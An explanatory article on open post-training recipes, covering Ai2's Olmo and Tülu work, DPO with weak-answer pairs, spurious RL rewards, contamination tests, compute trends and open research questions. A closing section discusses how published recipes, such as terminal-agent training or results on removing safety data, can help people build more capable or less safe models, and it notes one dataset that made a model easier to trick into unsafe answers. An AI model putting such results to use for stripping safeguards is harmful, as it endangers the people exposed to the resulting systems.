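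Several strong developers don't use MOPD, at least according to their papers. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with SFT and then RL on text and images together. Zhipu trained GLM-5 in successive RL stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general skills. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft combined three specialist models through SFT before a final RL run. Lambert called GLM-5 the latest leading open-weight model in February, so a developer didn't need MOPD to lead that group. Timbers said it wasn't clear how much MOPD improves on the SFT method Microsoft used. But Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those trained with MOPD, which suggests at least one closed lab finds it worthwhile. All of these recipes, with or without MOPD, use far more RL than Ai2's.

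### Why Ai2 stayed with the older recipe

Ai2 added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding it around large-scale RL. Lambert told Timbers that this was easier but left less room for improvement. Timbers thought that releasing Olmo 3 within a year of R1 was respectably fast. Lambert agreed it would have been fast if Ai2 had rebuilt R1's recipe. He also doubted that an RL-first recipe would have helped models of Olmo's size, so the decision may have done Olmo 3 little harm and mattered more for Ai2's later work.

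Another sign of the split is that Olmo 3 still uses DPO, which R1 and most of the leading recipes after it dropped. Lambert suspects that DPO helped Olmo 3 because much of its SFT data came from other companies' models and differed from what its own base model would write, and DPO fixed some of the resulting problems. A lab that generates its SFT data with its own models has fewer of these problems to fix. Timbers thinks labs also dropped DPO partly because of fashion, since NVIDIA reported large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super.

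Lambert puts much of the difference down to organisation. Large companies can assign a team to each specialist and let the teams work in parallel, while he said that Olmo 3's much simpler recipe was already close to the limit of what Ai2 could coordinate. Neither Ai2's structure nor the shape of its recipe had changed much since Tülu 3. Publishing a complex recipe in detail only partly helps. Companies and nonprofits ask Lambert for advice on their post-training, and he says he couldn't offer much without spending 20 hours a week on the details.

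Computing power is a growing obstacle too. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL took 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and will take 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pre-training's share will fall from 67% to 7%. Both companies' total computing has also grown enormously, so the amount of post-training computing an outside group has to match has grown even faster than the share. Lambert compares the situation to early 2023, when pre-training was becoming too expensive for most researchers.

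Much of this computing goes into long attempts at agent tasks. Microsoft AI measured a million attempts from one day of a production run:

| Task | Median time per attempt | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

At these speeds, a machine working on one attempt at a time would finish about 200 maths problems in a day but only 15 software tasks. GRPO needs several attempts at each task, which multiplies the computing required. Long attempts also use more memory, and grading with language models adds more computing.

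### Can funding or specialisation close the gap?

Ai2 already has some of the funding that Lambert thinks could solve the resource problem. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million over five years to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a programme that Ai2 leads. This is about 55 times what it cost to train the 32B version of Olmo 3, although it also has to pay for research and other models. Ten months later Lambert still saw open recipes falling behind. It is too early to judge the programme, but more computing power alone won't let Ai2 run a dozen specialist projects at once.

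Lambert also argues that open models should stop trying to match the best closed ones on every task. He is most excited by medium-sized models that do one job well and work alongside a closed model at a much lower price. According to his February essay, several companies that build agents had asked him for small, fast models to take over repetitive parts of the work. He also wrote that few good recipes exist for adapting a model to a specific domain, so this strategy still depends on better open recipes. Those would be easier to produce than a complete recipe, because training a single specialist with SFT and RL is only the first step of MOPD, and Lambert's notes describe that step as well understood.

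DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter model from December 2026, belongs to this narrower line of work. "DR" stands for deep research, which means searching for sources and writing an answer from them. A small team can train and study a model of this size without having to merge it with anything. Complete success at this one task would support Lambert's case for cheap specialists, but it wouldn't bring fully open general models any closer to Kimi or Claude. Fully open specialists also have to compete with small open-weight models such as Qwen3.8 27B, which companies can already adapt to their own needs.

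The argument for specialisation is partly economic. In an early 2026 essay in Interconnects, Lambert argued that open and closed models are "operating on different exponentials". Closed labs sell tightly integrated products to people who will pay extra for the best, especially programmers. Open models spread more slowly through many companies that run, adapt and sell them, but he expects their total market to become larger. That could well happen even if the gap in ability stays the same or grows. But the companies in that market can use open-weight models, so its growth wouldn't necessarily pay for fully open recipes.

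In the same essay, Lambert said it was "overblown" to claim that closed labs would gain an unassailable lead from recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The best evidence against him came in November 2026 from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

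If Anthropic keeps up this pace and an open project improves at Anthropic's old rate, the gap between them grows every year by a year of progress at the old rate. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to catch up, though METR studied only one company and a doubled pace does not make it impossible. Lambert has also sounded less certain since. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), he said in September that he and Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, were both very unsure where things were heading. In his Cornell talk two months later, he discussed which of his own past projects AI could now nearly automate. Ai2 and other open groups can also use AI to speed up their work, but they would need to gain at least as much from it as Anthropic does to stop the gap from widening.

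## What have open recipes done for the science of post-training?

Lambert argues that open recipes serve as research infrastructure because they let outsiders change one part of a known training process and see what follows. Ai2 has already paid for the original run and published checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so a researcher can replace one dataset, repeat only the affected stage and compare the result with Ai2's.

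Lambert wrote in Interconnects that on a visit to a top university he heard many graduate students say they were building on Olmo. This suggests that researchers use Olmo, but it doesn't show that their work has led to discoveries. Research on weak training data and on meaningless rewards is a better test of his argument.

### Learning from weak answers

For Tülu 3's DPO stage, Ai2 collected answers from strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to grade them. This approach assumed that a model improves by seeing answers better than its own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by keeping Tülu 3's prompts and 8B SFT model and replacing only the answers. A small model wrote every chosen answer, an even smaller one wrote every rejected answer, and no judge graded them. The table gives average scores on eleven tests.

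| Source of the DPO pairs | Score of the model behind the chosen answers | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model only) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. Chosen answers helped even when they came from a model 11 points worse than the student, as long as the rejected answers were worse still. Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, because the student learns from the difference, or delta, between the two answers.

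The contrast with imitation is clearest on GSM8K, the grade-school maths test. The student began at 76.0%, and the two Llama models scored 75.7% and 44.4%. DPO on their paired answers raised the student to 81.5%. Geng and Lambert report that SFT on the same answers lowered it to 70.3% in one case and 46.4% in the other, presumably when it imitated the weaker Llama.

In a simpler experiment by Geng and colleagues, DPO on such pairs taught a model to use more headings, but not how many. Llama 3.2 3B normally put about six bold headings in an answer. When they finetuned it on answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1.

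Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each model there is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction θ*. Training a student to prefer the labels of teacher c to those of a weaker teacher r moves it, on average, in proportion to

c/‖c‖ − r/‖r‖

The part of this step that points towards the truth is cos(c, θ*) − cos(r, θ*). It is positive whenever c is the more accurate teacher, even if the student is better than both. If the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, it is about 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. The step also contains the teachers' errors, and training can fail if these reinforce the student's own errors. Such failure is unlikely when there are many dimensions and the teachers' errors point in random directions. For a student that is 80% accurate, at least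 90% of such teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Real language models learn from similar text, so their errors may be less independent than the proof assumes.

Bigger gaps helped only up to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing Qwen's 72B model with its 14B or 32B model made the student worse, possibly because DPO was training it away from answers that were better than its own. The Qwen 3B pairs also left the student easier to trick into unsafe answers than the original Tülu 3 pairs did.

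Ai2 needed the idea within months, when it was building Olmo 3 Instruct. It first tried to update the old method with a better judge and better models to write the answers, but the average score was 55.4, against 55.5 with the data from OLMo 2. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new models were all so good that there was little difference between chosen and rejected answers. Ai2 then put weak models back into the pool and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, which raised the average to 57.4. Adding pairs from a large and a small Qwen model raised it to 60.4.

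The result was similar for the reasoning model. SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered a 7B development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO that paired the same answers with much worse ones raised it to 72.9. This supports the claim that contrast between answers matters, but it doesn't test whether weak answers suffice, since Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2.

A year after Tülu 3, an experiment on it had led to a better recipe. Lambert had hoped for this kind of progress, although some of Geng's co-authors also worked at Ai2, so the idea didn't have to spread far. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 team arrived at a similar kind of preference data.

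### Rewards that shouldn't work

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues asked how bad the reward in RLVR could be before training stopped helping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and measured the change in its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
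| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about maths, yet they produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with random and wrong rewards, and the OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

This warning mattered because many researchers were testing new RLVR methods only on Qwen. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods and found that both worked well on Qwen but often did nothing for other model families. A 20-point gain on Qwen may therefore mean that the reward is good, or only that Qwen improves with almost any reward.

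Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to how often Qwen2.5-Math writes Python code while working out a maths problem, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with meaningless rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%.

In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues argued that GRPO can strengthen such habits by itself through clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.9 can hit the lower limit, at 0.72, but not the upper one, which would be 1.08. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so a token that is already likely tends to become more likely.

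*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, lists two rival explanations. One is contamination: Qwen had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam written after Qwen's training. The other is that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them. The review leaves the question open.

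### What inspectable data adds

Qwen's weights can't settle the matter because Alibaba hasn't published the training data. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), another study of random rewards, the researchers found none of their datasets among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but on that basis they could only "believe" that there was no overlap.

Olmo 3 RL-Zero applies RLVR directly to a base model whose training text researchers can search. Ettinger and colleagues removed maths problems that matched the base model's training data or the tests, and ran RLVR on the remaining 13,300 or so. As a control, they repeated the training with random rewards. Scores stayed flat or fell, which they took as evidence that the test questions hadn't leaked into the base model's training data. An outside researcher could add test questions to that data, repeat the last part of the base model's training,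 and check whether random rewards then raise scores.

The control is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran RL on OLMo 2 7B checkpoints from different points in the base model's training, using newly generated arithmetic problems. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Once OLMo 2 had entered mid-training, the stage where Ai2 adds selected high-quality and task-focused data, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains, which leaked test questions can't explain because the problems were new.

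Mao and colleagues then trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. One came from the end of pre-training and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. The difference therefore had to come from the model being trained, not from the quality of the answers.

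Individual runs varied enormously. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80%. A few flat runs with random rewards are therefore weak evidence that the data is clean, and a large gain doesn't prove contamination. This makes direct searches of the training data more important.

This is the best example so far of what Lambert promised. None of the researchers worked at Ai2, and they needed intermediate checkpoints from the base model's training and a record of when the data changed, neither of which they could have got by downloading the finished model.

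### How much depends on full openness?

Companies that keep their data private have contributed at least as much to the methods. Ai2 coined the term RLVR in the Tülu 3 paper, but its claim to the idea is weaker. Shao and colleagues cite both Tülu 3 and DeepSeek's 2024 maths work when they introduce RLVR. In September 2024, OpenAI had already shown that o1's maths scores rose with more training compute, and DeepSeek released R1 only two months after Tülu 3, probably too soon to have built it on Ai2's paper. Lambert wrote that Ai2 was "too slow to react to reasoning models" although it had been doing similar work. Ai2 named the method and published a recipe for it, and DeepSeek showed how much it could do at scale. Olmo 3's RL algorithm is a variant of DeepSeek's GRPO, and MOPD came from Xiaomi.

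Much of the research above also didn't require full openness. Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3's prompts and its SFT model, which was built on a Llama base model whose training data Meta has never published. Shao and colleagues discovered the odd behaviour in Qwen, an open-weight model.

The same is true of Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), whose *Tmax* is a recipe for agents that operate a computer through terminal commands. They cheaply generated large numbers of practice tasks and used RL to train open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their 9B model scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of terminal tasks, and beat much larger models from earlier work. They released the data, models and code in June. By August, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) had acknowledged the release as "instrumental to this work".

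An open post-training recipe is enough for questions about post-training alone, whatever the base model. Researchers need full openness when a result may come from the base model's training, as with random rewards. This claim is narrower than Lambert's general argument, but it covers a question that affects how researchers should read much of the RLVR literature.

### Do the findings carry over?

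A result from a 7B model and a simple recipe may not hold in a large company's pipeline. Geng and colleagues focused on DPO and a few base models, and most leading labs have since dropped DPO. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from spurious rewards, so the effect changes with size even within the range they tested.

Even a documented recipe is hard to change. Geng and Lambert explain that researchers study preference tuning in isolation, while in practice the rest of the pipeline is changing at the same time. In their example, one SFT model scored worse than another but became much better after DPO, so someone improving the SFT stage alone would have picked the wrong model. Olmo 3's developers also found that adding coding prompts to the DPO data could lower coding scores.

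Even Ai2 doesn't know which of its choices mattered, because RL runs were too long and expensive to test every combination of data and settings. Partly for that reason, the 32B model reused the 7B model's data mixture. Outsiders who use the recipe therefore adopt many untested choices, but they can test them one at a time, and RL-Zero is a smaller place to start. They couldn't do this with a paper from a company that withholds its data. The findings most likely to carry over are probably warnings, such as not to trust results from a single model family, because a large lab can apply them without using the same recipe.

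### Published methods as a risk

A recipe can spread dangerous abilities in a way that one set of weights can't, because people can apply it to other models, including stronger ones released later. Tmax, for example, is a recipe for terminal skills that worked across several model families, and those skills are useful for breaking into software as well as maintaining it. Publishing what each dataset does can also help people with good or bad aims. People who want safer models can learn from Ai2's test of removing Tülu 3's safety data, but others can use the same results to decide what to leave out.

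The defence of releasing OLMo's weights is that they add little risk while stronger open-weight models are available. The same defence applies to most recipes, and using a recipe also requires computing power, skill and a good base model. The defence is weaker for recipes that are the best available for a narrow skill, and publication is hard to undo. The risk therefore depends on the skill being taught, so a recipe for grade-school maths needs much less caution than one for terminal agents.

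### Questions still open

At Cornell in November 2026, Lambert said the open post-training literature had "a lot of empty space" in ideas that would matter in five years or more. He listed six underexplored questions in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026).

One question is how to find scaling laws for RL, which predict how much a model will improve with more training. Finding them requires many runs that use the same data and starting model and differ only in size. Mao and colleagues' work suggests that researchers also need to vary how the base model is trained. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints both scored 3.5% before RL, but their best runs with the same correctly rewarded RL reached 8.5% and 55%. A law based on the starting score alone would not have predicted that difference.

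Lambert also asks how to build open RL environments at scale. The leading labs buy theirs privately, and other researchers can't repeat an experiment without its tasks. Tmax is an early answer to his question for terminal work.

Character training concerns how developers give a model its personality and how this affects safety and trust. Models trained on other models' answers sometimes introduce themselves as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, a problem Geng and Lambert ran into while working on Olmo 3's data. With an open recipe, a researcher can find the training examples that cause such a trait, change them and retrain.

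Reasoning efficiency, or getting a good answer with less text, depends on how the post-training stages interact. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 limited how much longer the chosen answers in its chat data could be than the rejected ones. This lowered some scores after DPO, but the model was better after RL, which only someone able to rerun both stages could have found out. Perhaps the model improved because it made better use of a fixed answer length.

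Lambert's last two questions are how to design harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context, and how systems of several models improve as they grow. The need for open recipes is less obvious here, because researchers can study both questions with open-weight models or even through a closed model's service. They need a recipe once they want to train a model to work inside a particular harness or alongside other models.
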